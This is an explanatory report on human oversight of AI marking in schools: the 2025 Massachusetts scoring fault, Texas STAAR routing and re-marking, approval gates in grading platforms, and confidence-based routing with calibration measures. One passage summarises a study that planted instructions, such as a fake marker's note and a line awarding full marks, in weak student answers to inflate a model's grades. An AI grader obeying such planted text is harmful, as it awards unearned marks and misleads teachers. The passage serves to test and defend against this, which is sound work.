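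### The 2025 fault in Massachusetts

Massachusetts combines machine and human marks differently depending on the pupils' grade. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page from the state's education department (DESE) last updated in September 2025, describes the procedure for the state's annual tests, the MCAS. In third to eighth grade, when pupils are roughly 8 to 14, the machine marks each English essay first, and trained people also mark 10% of the essays. In tenth grade, every essay gets one machine mark and one human mark. If the machine cannot mark an essay, a person does.

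*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, describes a technical fault that gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays in summer 2025. The affected essays came from 145 school districts. Each year, the state education department sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems. In mid-July, a teacher at a Lowell elementary school noticed that some marks did not fit the pupils' essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, looked at three of the essays. Two of the marks seemed to be off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had a mark of zero out of seven, and she gave it six.

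After the department learned of the district's concerns, Cognia, the company that runs the marking, investigated and had the affected essays re-marked. The department also rechecked how marks were distributed in randomly chosen batches, which could show whether the fault had affected other essays. The department had resolved the problem by early August, before families normally receive full reports in the fall.

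The 10% check should have had plenty of chances to find this fault. If the fault struck essays at random, people would have marked about 140 of the 1,400 affected. They may have done so before the fault occurred, or the 140 anomalous results may have gone unnoticed among some 75,000 comparisons, most of which showed ordinary disagreements of about a point. If every gap of three or more points had gone to an investigator, a zero that deserved a six would have been much harder to miss.

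Crocker-Roberge suggested that marking only 10% of essays by hand might not be enough for such high-stakes results. Doubling that share would have directly corrected about 140 more wrong marks. But the sample of 75,000 was already large enough to reveal the fault, so the department would probably have gained more by examining the large gaps between machine and human marks in that sample. The Lowell teacher had only a few essays to compare, but knew the pupils who wrote them.

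### How Texas combines the arrangements

The State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) is the largest of these programmes with a detailed public record. More than 3.2 million students took its reading tests in spring 2026. Texas began using an automated engine for written answers in December 2023, and combines routing with a random sample check. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how this worked for 9.69 million answers to 24 questions (16 short-answer and eight essay). Cambium Assessment and Pearson ran the marking, and Cambium supplied the engine.

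The engine marks every answer. It then sends people a random sample of about 10%, along with answers that look unusual or that it marked with low confidence. The people do not see the machine mark, and their mark is final. In spring 2024, people marked 28% of the answers and the engine alone marked the rest.

Texas also has an adjudication rule, but it applies to differences between two human readers. Two readers mark every essay that the engine sends on. Each gives up to three points for ideas and up to two for conventions, which cover spelling, grammar and punctuation. If their marks for ideas are 1 and 2, the student gets the sum, 3 out of 6. If the marks are 1 and 3, an expert reads the essay, and the student gets double the expert's mark. Only a quarter of the short answers sent to people get a second reader, and an expert settles any difference between the two marks.

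Cambium retrained the engine on part of the random sample, so that the engine reflected how students had answered that year's questions, and then used the new version to mark every answer again. During the test, the agency also received four reports each day, which covered how many answers each rule was sending to people and how well the engine agreed with people, both on the random sample and on the answers selected by the other rules. A sudden rise in unusual answers, for instance, might mean that students were writing in ways that were not in the engine's training data. According to The Austin Chronicle, if the engine stops matching human marks closely enough, the agency's policy is to pause marking, reprogram the engine and re-mark all affected answers.

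All 24 questions met the agency's standards on the full random sample. Each of the engine's two models agreed with a human reader about as often as two readers agreed with each other. Agreement was less close on the total for ideas, which is out of 6. The engine's total matched the human one exactly on 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the question, and was more than one point away on 7% to 13%. Agreement was probably somewhat better on the essays that kept their machine marks, because the random sample also includes essays on which the engine's confidence was low.

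The standards may be too lenient for an engine that marks alone. The agency took most of its thresholds from the 2012 framework, including a QWK of at least 0.7 for essays and an average difference between machine and human marks of no more than 0.15 standard deviations. Williamson explains that the framework proposed its thresholds for machine marks that check or accompany a human mark, and advised that a machine marking alone might need stricter ones. In Texas, the engine marked nearly three quarters of answers alone. On one third-grade question worth two points, its average mark was 0.91 and the human average was 0.81. The standardised difference was 0.13, so the question passed under the 0.15 limit.

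One group of essays seems to get no human check. The engine gives zero to essays of eight words or fewer, essays copied mostly from the passage or the question, and a few other types, without sending them to people. These made up about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of those in third grade. The random sample was correspondingly smaller, at 9.0% of all essays and 8.5% in third grade, which suggests that it excluded them. Most of the zeros are surely right, but a fault in the rule that detects copying could go unnoticed.

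Marks for simple answers that never go through the engine can also need correcting. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that content experts re-marked some of these answers, which consist of a typed number, word or phrase, during an annual review. The changes raised the official ratings of nine schools and five districts.

### What re-marking in Texas can show

School districts can ask Texas to have a person re-mark an answer. Requests for the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). More than 13,300 results went up in 2026, about one for every five requests.

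The engine had given 58% of the marks that were raised, and people had given 42%. The engine had marked about three quarters of all answers, so it accounted for a smaller share of the corrections than of the marking. This does not prove that it was more accurate than people, because people mark many of the hardest answers and districts choose which answers to challenge. Marks changed on less than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests, but this is a poor guide to the error rate because most answers were never rechecked.

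A changed mark is also weak evidence that the first one was wrong. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* quotes an opinion by the Texas judge Scott Brister, who reasoned that re-marking shows whether the engine's mark and a person's mark matched, but not necessarily which was right. It would be much better evidence if two people who could not see the first mark re-marked a random set of answers, including some that nobody had challenged.

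Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency (2026) has also automatically re-marked essays when a student's total is within one point of the boundary with the next performance level, such as that between not meeting the standard and approaching it. This is another form of routing, but it selects essays by how much a small error would matter to the student, regardless of the engine's confidence. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that the rule affected 23% of reading tests in third to eighth grade in Northside, a San Antonio district. The rule helps only students just below a boundary, so it does not correct a mark that was a point too high and allowed a student to pass.

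Beyond that rule, whether a student gets a re-mark depends on the district. A request costs $50 unless the mark changes, so a district needs staff who can pick the tests most likely to change and money to pay for unsuccessful requests. Dallas sent in more than 5,100 reading tests, and 34% received a higher mark. North East, another San Antonio district, sent in none because it expected no benefit to its results or school ratings. Some districts told KSAT that the automatic re-marking had freed money for more requests, and one used that money to challenge the marks of students who were two points below a boundary.

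Texas's education agency estimates that marking every essay by hand instead of using the engine would take four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. Three shorter tests will replace the present test from the 2027–28 school year, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026).

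## How a mandatory approval gate works

In Texas, the engine's mark can become a pupil's result without anyone reading the essay. A mandatory approval gate is meant to prevent this by holding every mark until an authorised person approves it. How well it works depends on details such as how many marks one click approves and what happens to essays that arrive late.

### The states a mark passes through

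A gate is a set of states and rules for moving between them. Platforms name the states differently and often merge some of them, but a complete gate has five.

| State | Who sees the mark | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | Staff | A reviewer opens the work |
| Under review | Staff | An authorised person approves the mark, changed or unchanged |
| Approved | Staff | Someone with permission releases it |
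| Released | Staff and the student | An appeal, a newly found error or new work reopens it |
| Reopened | Staff, though the student may still see the old mark | A reviewer takes it back into review |

Under a mandatory approval gate, a mark can move to "released" only from "approved". Suppose a model gives a history essay 12 out of 20. A teaching assistant reads the essay and raises the mark to 14, the course leader approves it, and the student sees it on Friday with the rest of the class. On Monday the student points out that the scan cut off the last page. The course leader reopens the mark, and any mark the assistant then proposes needs new approval. In this example, the assistant may change marks but not approve them. Many courses let one person do both, which is quicker but leaves nobody to check the reviewer.

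An approval covers one version of the student's work, marked with one version of the rubric by one version of the model. If any of these changes, the approver has not seen the new result. Under a strict gate, a late essay therefore starts as a draft and waits for its own review, even if every other student already has a result. A change to the rubric reopens every mark made under the old one. CoGrader, a marking tool for teachers, prevents this by locking a submission's rubric once the teacher has approved the submission.

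When staff run the model again, the new mark should appear as a draft beside the approved one, because overwriting the approved mark would discard a person's decision. Existing products differ in whether they preserve staff decisions. Gradescope, a marking platform owned by Turnitin, can re-run its automatic marking of multiple-choice and short-answer questions. According to Gradescope's *How do I regrade existing student submissions after changing the outline*, this keeps any adjustments that staff made by hand unless they tick a box to remove them. The AI marking tool in Canvas, a platform that many universities and schools use to run their courses, has a Reset button that replaces all the existing ratings and comments on a submission, and the teacher cannot undo this.

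### A course with two gates

The notebook marker that Hajizada and colleagues used in their machine-learning course has one gate before marking and another before release. At the first gate, staff must inspect and edit the rubric that the model drafted before marking can start. The software then computes a hash of the final rubric, a short code that changes if anyone alters any character. It stores the hash with every marked question, along with the model's name and the time. If an instructor corrects the rubric halfway through marking the class, they can tell from the hashes which marks came from the old version.

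Between the two gates, the software runs its own checks. The model has to return its answer in a fixed format, and the software adjusts any mark outside the permitted range to fall within it. If the output is incomplete, the software retries a limited number of times and then flags the question for review. It also flags any submission that contains hidden characters, which a student might use to give the model concealed instructions.

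These checks can stop a mark of 14 out of 10, but not a 7 that should have been a 6. The researchers tested this by planting instructions, including a fake note from a marker and a line awarding 10 out of 10, in deliberately weak answers. None of the six kinds of attack raised GPT-4.1's marks. With the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, all six raised the marks on one ten-mark question, by an average of one mark. The inflated marks were in the right format and range, so a person would have to read the notebook to catch them.

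At the second gate, staff work through a queue of students and can start with the answers the model labels as low-confidence. But over five runs of the same homework, 7.9% of GPT-5's confidence labels changed, while none of GPT-4.1's did.

Marks cannot reach students automatically, because the instructor has to upload an exported file to Gradescope and release the grades there. But Hajizada and colleagues do not describe anything that blocks the export until staff have opened every notebook. The instructors did review every mark, which is manageable in a class of 24. The researchers did not measure how long the review took, and they leave open whether the approach would work in the very large courses that most need automated marking.

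### Approving the rubric or approving the marks

In the notebook course, reviewing the rubric took 15 to 30 minutes per assignment, and a correction at that stage applies to every student. Suppose the draft rubric takes two marks off anyone who prepares the data differently from the reference solution, and nine of 23 students do so for good reasons. A single edit before marking fixes the problem. If nobody catches it then, the reviewer at the release gate has to either notice the same unfair deduction nine times or correct the rubric and mark the whole class again, which reopens every mark already approved.

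The weakness of the earlier gate is that staff approve the rubric before they have seen any answers. Hajizada and colleagues found that open-ended questions remained the main source of uncertainty, because no list of deductions can cover every valid answer. A good rubric also doesn't stop a model from misreading a graph or missing a page. Approving the rubric may be nearly enough for one-word answers, but essays and proofs need the later gate too.

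A third option is to approve a few trial marks before the machine marks the rest. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pensieve Grader*, describe how their company's platform for handwritten university science and mathematics does this. The instructor corrects a small number of machine-marked answers, and the system turns the corrections into written guidance for the model, which the instructor can edit. In their example, a student has to explain why a new term in a proof differs from the earlier ones. Under this guidance, the model should accept even a brief explanation. The instructor could not have known from a rubric entry such as "insufficient explanation" how the model would interpret it.

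Commercial tools often have a much weaker gate at this stage. Since August 2026, Gemini, Google's AI model, has been able to draft a rubric from an assignment in Google Classroom. Google (2026) says that teachers can review and edit the criteria before adding them, but teachers can also add them unread. The Canvas tool will not run if any criterion or rating lacks a title or description, so it checks the rubric for completeness but not quality.

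### How much one click approves

In a class of 30 students who each answer ten questions, a reviewer could approve 300 separate responses, 30 whole scripts or one batch. A reviewer who reads all the answers to one question can easily notice that the machine treated similar answers differently. Approving one student at a time makes it easier to follow an argument from one answer to the next, as the linked notebook questions require. A single approval for the batch makes sense after a check on the batch as a whole, such as comparing its average with a sample of human marks, but it isn't evidence that anyone looked at the individual answers.

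In Gradescope, a person approves answers in groups. Gradescope's *AI-assisted grading and answer groups* explains that the AI can sort handwritten one-line answers, including mathematical ones, into groups with the same content. A person checks each suggested group, removes anything that does not belong, confirms the group, and then chooses one mark for every answer in it. Two hundred answers might need only a dozen marking decisions. Turnitin's *Design principles of AI-assisted grading* stresses that the AI does not mark the work, which is fair because the AI only proposes that certain answers are the same.

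A grouping error still leads to a wrong mark if the reviewer misses it, for example by overlooking one answer with a minus sign in a group of 40 answers without one. When staff upload more scripts later, the AI tries to fit them into the existing groups and staff have to confirm the groups again, which is how a strict gate should treat late work. The safeguard is weaker for re-mark requests. By default, a correction applies only to the student who asked, so classmates with the same answer keep the old mark unless the marker chooses to change the whole group.

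An "approve all" button lets a teacher approve the marks for 30 essays with one click, and the software cannot detect whether the teacher has read the essays. A teacher who has approved each mark separately has good reason to release them all at once, so that no student gets a result early. A platform that uses the same button for both steps cannot distinguish bulk approval from the bulk release of marks already approved.

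Google Classroom has an extreme version of the batch action, "Grade all", which gives every student the same mark on an assignment, with options to overwrite existing marks and return the work immediately (Google, 2025). Google intends it partly for exercises that earn credit for completion, where it is harmless. If a teacher used it with both options after a careful review, it would erase the reviewed marks and release the new ones in one step. Since March 2026, Gradescope has shown a confirmation message with the number of students about to receive grades. The message may prevent an accidental release, but it appears whether or not anyone has read the work carefully.

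### What the software enforces and what it leaves to staff

A school can tell teachers to check every machine mark, or it can use software that will not release a mark until someone has acted on it. The two often look alike in product documentation. Canvas's AI marking tool became generally available on 18 April 2026, switched off by default. Instructure, which makes Canvas, describes the process in *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader*. The teacher opens a submission and clicks Auto-Evaluate, and the software fills in a rating and comment for each criterion. According to the page, teachers "must review and approve" everything the AI has produced, but the software requires only a click on Submit Assessment.

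By default, that click also releases the mark, because Canvas posts marks automatically. Students then see a mark as soon as the teacher submits it, according to Kent State University's *Quick Tip*. The manual setting separates approval from release by keeping marks hidden until the teacher clicks Post Grades. But SBCTC's *How do I select a grade posting policy for a course*, from the body that oversees Washington state's community and technical colleges, warns that switching to manual does not hide marks that students can already see.

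Some institutions deal with this through policy. The University of Manchester's *Managing the release of grades* tells staff that every course should use manual posting and that they should not change the setting, so that there is time for moderation. The software presumably lets staff change it, or they would not need the warning. Instructure enforces a firmer limit on Canvas's general AI assistant, which can carry out tasks in a course. Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent can't do* lists changing marks in the gradebook among the things the assistant is designed not to do.

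Google's developer guide, *Set & update grades*, explains that Google Classroom stores two marks for each piece of work, a draft grade that only teachers can see and an assigned grade that students receive. When a teacher returns the work, Classroom copies the draft grade into the assigned grade. This separation is a sound basis for an approval gate, but developers who connect an outside marking program can choose whether to use it. Their program can set only the draft grade, which Google recommends when teachers will review the marks, or it can set both. The guide also shows how a program can return the work. Wayground, a teaching platform with an AI marker, writes its marks to Classroom as drafts, so students do not see them until the teacher returns the work.

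Google gives its own AI a smaller role in grading. Gemini can draft private comments on written assignments, which the teacher edits before sharing, according to Google's *Educators can now get help drafting personalized guidance on written assignments* (2026). When Google connected the Gemini app to Classroom in June 2026, the app could not enter grades or send private feedback directly, according to Google's *Make Gemini more helpful and relevant to your teaching goals* (2026).

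Gradescope separates marking from publishing grades. Gradescope's *Reviewing Grades* explains that students see nothing until staff click Publish Grades, and then only if someone has finished marking their whole submission. Staff can also unpublish grades. Any instructor or teaching assistant can mark any assignment in the course and, by default, edit the rubric. *Grading submissions with rubrics* describes settings that restrict editing to instructors or lock the rubric completely.

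| Platform and setting | Last human step before the student sees the mark |
|---|---|
| Canvas, automatic posting (default) | The teacher clicks Submit Assessment |
| Canvas, manual posting | The teacher clicks Post Grades |
| Google Classroom, outside program writes drafts only | The teacher returns the work |
| Google Classroom, outside program writes both marks and returns the work | None for that mark |
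| Gradescope, answer groups | An instructor clicks Publish Grades |

In the fourth row, a teacher once gave the program permission to act and may not have looked at a mark since. The other rows all include a human action, but a teacher can perform it without reading the answer.

### A gate that staff can set by confidence

Pensieve lets instructors set how strict the gate is. Its model labels each mark as high, medium or low confidence. For each level, instructors can show or hide the machine mark, show or hide the typed transcription of the student's handwriting, and decide whether a person has to confirm the mark. Hiding the mark lets an instructor judge the answer independently. The gate covers every mark only if confirmation is required at all three levels. If it is required only for low and medium confidence, the system is routing, because high-confidence marks go through without a person.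 Yang and colleagues suggest that instructors may rely entirely on the machine for homework but might trust only its high-confidence marks in exams.

The makers report that 95.4% of high-confidence marks were accurate and that the platform cuts marking time by 65% on average. Both figures describe the looser settings. The time saving is an estimate, which assumes that instructors spend the average marking time on every answer except those the machine marked correctly with high confidence. If 200 students each answer ten questions, a 65% saving means that the machine marked 1,300 of the 2,000 answers correctly with high confidence. At 95.4% accuracy, it also marked about 63 incorrectly with high confidence. The estimate includes the time to re-mark those 63 answers but not the time to find them among the 1,363, so an instructor who confirmed every mark properly would save less.

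### Deadlines, late work and automatic return

A deadline can weaken a gate if the software releases marks that nobody has finished reviewing, because a missing review then counts as approval. The software can instead keep those marks hidden. Canvas now lets instructors schedule the release of marks and comments. This requires the manual posting setting, and comments must be released no later than marks (University of Toronto, 2026). Instructure suggests using the schedule to hold feedback until moderation is complete, which works if moderation finishes on time or someone remembers to move the date. Gradescope avoids this problem because it has no timer, so an instructor has to release the marks by hand (University of Leeds, *Publish grades*).

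Late work is a problem because it arrives after reviewers have finished checking marks. Suppose an instructor using Canvas's automatic setting finds a mistake in some released marks and hides them to check. A late essay then comes in, and a teaching assistant marks it. SBCTC's *How do I use posting policies in a course?* explains that hiding affects only marks already entered, so the late student sees the new mark immediately while the others stay hidden. In Gradescope, a late script in a published assignment seems to become visible as soon as someone has marked its last question, without anyone clicking Publish again.

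According to Google's *Grades*, Google Classroom automatically gives missing assignments a draft mark, which is zero unless the teacher picks another default. Because the mark is a draft, the teacher can remove it before the student receives it.

Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher, recalls in *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (2026) coming back from two days of school trips in 2024 to about 450 unmarked assignments. The tool he built marked designs, code and photographs of physical work against a rubric. It could also return the mark and a comment to the student without any action from him, even on late work. Then a student told him how much an encouraging comment had meant and that it had motivated the student to redo the assignment. Swanson had neither written the comment nor seen it.

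The student believed that a teacher had judged the work, but no teacher had. Nothing in the comment was wrong, so a more accurate model would not have solved this problem. In April 2026, Swanson removed automatic return and the automatic marking of late work. The tool now puts every draft mark and comment on a dashboard, where he can edit, override, reject or return them in one pass. He insists that the teacher has to check the work against the rubric and take responsibility for the result, and that glancing at the mark and clicking does not count as review. The dashboard makes this kind of review possible but does not ensure that he does it.

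Some errors could get past a careful reviewer. Swanson's tool has occasionally deducted points for work it failed to see, usually because the handwriting was faint or the screenshot cut off part of the page. A reviewer looking at the same screenshot may miss the work too. In these cases the students came to Swanson, who looked at their work and restored the points. He has found that students challenge the AI more readily than they would challenge him.

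### What a log can prove

Most platforms keep some record of changes to marks. For each change, Google Classroom stores the time, the new mark, the type of change and the account of the teacher who made it. Canvas keeps a similar record, which administrators can search by course, marker, student or assignment, according to La Salle University. The notebook system records the model and rubric behind each mark. If a fault like the one in Massachusetts came from one version of a model or rubric, staff could use this record to find every mark that version produced without rereading the whole class's work.

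None of these records shows that anyone read the work. Timing can expose a sham review much more easily than it can confirm a real one. Suppose two teachers each approve machine marks for 30 essays of 1,500 words. The first approves all 30 within 45 seconds and changes nothing, which is strong evidence that no review took place, unless this teacher had read the essays beforehand, perhaps on paper. The second spreads the approvals over three hours, about the time it takes to read 45,000 words, and changes four marks. A careful review would produce a log like this, but so could a teacher who left the window open while doing something else and adjusted a few marks at random.

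If the machine gives an essay 14 and the teacher approves 14, the log entry is the same whether the teacher read the essay and agreed or never opened it. An auditor can learn more from a changed mark, provided that the system kept the original. On Canvas, a teacher can change the AI's ratings before clicking Submit Assessment. A log that starts at submission would omit the AI's suggestion, so an auditor couldn't use it to work out how often teachers overrode the AI.

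Even the name in a log may not show who decided a mark. An outside program connected to Google Classroom acts with a teacher's permission, so the history would presumably list that teacher as having changed the mark. An auditor would also need the program's own records to tell which marks the teacher decided and which the program set automatically.

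## Sending uncertain marks to a person

Many routing systems accept a machine mark only if the software's confidence in it reaches a chosen threshold, and send the remaining answers to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, notes that the Intelligent Essay Assessor, which predates current language models, sent essays to people when its confidence was low. *Balancing Cost and Quality* (2022) applied a confidence threshold to short answers, and trained markers re-marked every answer below it.

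### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of answers whose machine mark the system accepts. Selective risk is the share of accepted marks that are wrong. Suppose a system marks ten short answers with these confidences.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
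| Machine mark | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

The threshold determines how many marks the system accepts and how many of those are wrong.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |

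The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) plot accuracy instead of risk, which turns the curve upside down. A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 here raises the risk, because two correct marks go to a person while the wrong mark on answer 4 is kept.

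Selective risk excludes the answers that people mark. If people mark those answers perfectly, a threshold of 0.80 leaves one wrong mark among the ten, so the residual error (the share of all marks still wrong at the end) is 10%.

### Where the confidence comes from

The cheapest way to find uncertain marks is to ask the model how confident it is. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had each model return a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to a 0–1 range. Burleigh asked for the probability that the judgement was correct, and placed this request after the mark so that the model had to give the mark first.

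Another method is to run the marking several times and count how often the runs agree. If four out of five runs award the point, the system awards it with a confidence of 0.8. This multiplies the computation needed, and the runs can consistently agree on a wrong mark.

Token probability measures confidence using the probabilities a language model calculates for every possible next word or part of a word. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.85 and then writes "yes" as its verdict, the confidence is 0.85. Many users cannot get these numbers. Burleigh reports that Anthropic does not provide them and that OpenAI turns them off for models that reason before answering.

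### Measuring calibration

A system is well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the marks with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system is from this. Researchers sort the marks into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and calculate:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the total number of marks, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that are right, conf_b is their average confidence, and Σ means adding up over all the bins. Two bins are enough for the ten answers above. The five marks with a confidence of at least 0.9 have an average confidence of 0.946, but the share that are right is 0.8, a gap of 0.146. The other five have an average confidence of 0.73 and the share that are right is 0.6, a gap of 0.13. Each bin holds half the marks, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.146 + 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.138.

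A system can have a low ECE even when its confidences are useless for routing. If the system had given all ten marks a confidence of 0.7, its ECE would be zero, because seven of the ten are right, but no threshold could separate the right marks from the wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right mark has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. With the confidences the system actually gave, the right mark has the higher confidence in 16 of the 21 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.76.

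Developers can often improve calibration with a set of answers that people have already marked. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) uses temperature scaling, which divides the logarithms of the model's probabilities by a number T and then converts the results back to probabilities. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two possible marks become 0.75 and 0.25. The more probable mark stays the same, but the system is less confident in it. The best T was 0.337 for answers from a data mining course, which raised the confidences, and 1.816 for answers from engineering courses, which lowered them. Developers therefore have to tune T separately for each kind of assessment.

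### How much marking the machine can take over

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested seven open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on three collections of science answers. The models judged whether each answer satisfied a rubric item, and were typically right 70% to 78% of the time. The best run, by Llama-3.3-70B with self-reported confidence, covered 19.5% of answers at 5% risk. Out of 1,000 answers, it would mark 195, about ten of them wrongly, and people would mark the other 805. GPT-OSS-120B was the best-calibrated model, yet it covered only 11.5% of the same collection at that risk. Coverage was much lower for long chemistry answers, where the four larger models averaged only 3.8% even at 10% risk.

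Agreement between runs was also a weak guide to accuracy in Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*. They ran an older open model, Qwen 2.5-72B, ten times on each science answer and accepted a mark only if enough runs agreed. When the model chose between five categories, such as correct, contradictory and irrelevant, the strictest threshold cut the share of marks accepted from 92.8% to 54% but raised their accuracy only from 59.3% to 64.1%. By these figures, the model had been right on about 53% of the extra answers sent to people, so the threshold did little to separate good marks from bad ones. With only two categories, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.1% as the share accepted fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

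Combining several signals works better. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, trained a small statistical model on the three kinds of confidence, the length of the answer, and how consistently people had marked similar answers. When they held back the least certain 40% of answers, accuracy on the rest was about 90%, compared with 70.4% on all answers. The method needs human marks for some of the new answers, 10% in this case.

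The studies disagree about which single signal is best calibrated. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.166 for self-reported confidence, 0.229 for agreement between runs and 0.235 for token probability. Cong and colleagues found that agreement between runs did best, at 0.029, followed by self-reported confidence at 0.051 and token probability at 0.096. Cong's team recalibrated every signal before comparing them, while Vasquez Ferrer's team used the raw numbers, which may explain much of the difference. Anyone who cannot recalibrate probably has more reason to start with self-reported confidence.

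Newer models can do much better, but the quality of their confidence scores still varies. Burleigh, who works at the online learning organisation Khan Academy, tested small commercial models on 2,100 judgements of how well high-school students had explained their mathematical reasoning to a chatbot. The AUROC was 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.757 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.678 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The Gemini model used only three different confidence values, almost always close to 1.

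Claude Haiku's marks matched the majority of three experts 91.7% of the time, so it could have met a 10% risk limit without sending anything to a person. Coverage depends on the model's accuracy as well as its confidence, so current models can exceed the 19.5% figure. But Burleigh used only yes-or-no criteria on which experts mostly agreed, and the right answer was "no" in three-quarters of cases. Essays are likely to be harder to mark.

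### Choosing the threshold

The school or exam board should base the threshold on how much risk it will accept. Human marking offers a rough benchmark. In Burleigh's data, individual experts disagreed with the majority in 3.4% of their judgements, although this slightly understates disagreement because each expert's own vote counted towards the majority.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes how to set thresholds from a chosen risk limit when language models judge the answers of other AI systems. Coverage fell as the limit tightened, and fell further when the answers were harder to judge. On one set of questions, the best judge covered only 53% of the answers from the stronger of two tested systems, even with a 20% limit.

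Staff also need enough human-marked answers to test the threshold. If the system accepts its own marks for 50 of these answers and all are correct, the true error rate for accepted marks could still be about 6%. Staff therefore cannot show that the rate is below 5% from one assignment in a course with 30 students.

For essays, which have many possible marks, a system can return a range of marks instead of a single confidence score. *Beyond the Score* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of marks guaranteed to contain the true mark at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A clear essay might get {8}, and one that is hard to mark might get {6, 7, 8, 9}. An exam board could accept the mark when the set contains only one and send the other essays to human markers.

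This rule is less safe than the 90% suggests, because the guarantee applies to all the essays together, not separately to those with a single mark. If 40 essays out of 100 get a single mark, and all ten of the permitted misses fall among them, a quarter of the accepted marks are wrong. The board would have to measure the error rate among the single-mark essays separately.

### Learning from corrections

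When a person re-marks an uncertain answer, the system can learn from the correction. In CHiL(L)Grader, a small language model is first trained on earlier exams. During a new exam, people mark the answers below the threshold, and the developers train the model further on those marks. They mix in older examples of similar questions so that the model doesn't forget what it learned earlier. They then recalibrate the model and move to the next batch.

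After one round of this extra training on the data mining course, the system accepted 46 of 131 answers (35.1%). Weighted kappa with the human marks was 0.882 for the accepted answers and 0.535 for those it sent to people. Before the extra training, kappa for the accepted answers was 0.458.

The corrections probably did not cause most of this gain. In the first round, the system had rejected only about three of 130 answers, so the model had very few corrections to learn from. The older examples, the recalibration or chance could also have contributed. Raikote and colleagues used existing human marks as the corrections, so no teachers took part. Results elsewhere were uneven. On the engineering answers, further training made little difference, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increased kappa from 0.672 to 0.840 and cut coverage from 90.3% to 44.6%.

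A model in a loop like this also learns only from the answers that people see. If it confidently gives full marks to anyone who uses a certain keyword, nobody corrects those marks and the model keeps making the mistake. Recalibration has a similar problem. Raikote and colleagues recalibrate on the accepted answers, which already had human marks. In a real exam, nobody would have marked those answers unless staff also checked a random sample.

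People can correct the model's marking instructions instead of its marks. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends experts questions about the rubric, such as whether a vague phrase in an answer satisfies a criterion. It starts with questions that arise from its lowest-confidence marks. The system turns useful replies into extra marking rules and leaves the experts' original rubric unchanged. Staff can read and edit these rules, unlike changes inside the model. In the experiments, however, another language model answered many of the questions in place of a person.

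### Confident errors and unfamiliar questions

Routing cannot catch a wrong mark that comes with high confidence. In the tests by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, all five runs agreed on 89.5% of answers, though roughly a quarter of the marks were wrong. Even if every split vote had produced a wrong mark, more than half of the wrong marks must have been unanimous. In Burleigh's study, Claude Haiku made about 174 wrong judgements and flagged 139 judgements, right and wrong, for a larger model to review. At least 35 errors therefore went unflagged, and probably many more, because some of the flagged judgements were right.

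A prompt can make the model mark a whole class harshly. Sending uncertain marks to a person may also miss this problem, because the model can mark harshly on every run without any sign of uncertainty. Checks for harshness therefore have to include answers that the model marked with high confidence.

A threshold can also fail on questions unlike those used to set it. Raikote and colleagues tested their system on four successive batches of school science answers, all to questions it had not been trained on. Kappa on the accepted marks was 0.436 in the first batch, 0.764 in the second, 0.410 in the third and 0.715 in the fourth. A teacher who trusted the system after the second batch would have accepted 43.2% of the marks in the third, where agreement was much lower. This is a serious problem for public exams with new questions every year, because the exam board would need people to mark some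 answers to each new question before it could trust the threshold.

### Unequal routing between groups

A threshold that works well on average can work badly for one group of students. Suppose 1,000 students take a test, and 200 of them are writing in their second language.

| | First-language writers | Second-language writers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Accepted unseen | 560 | 100 | 660 |
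| Wrong among accepted | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Coverage | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Selective risk | 2% | 12% | 3.5% |

The system meets a 5% risk limit overall. But second-language writers have six times the risk when the machine marks their answers without human review, even though it sends more of their answers to people. Someone looking only at the routing rates might wrongly conclude that this group was getting extra protection.

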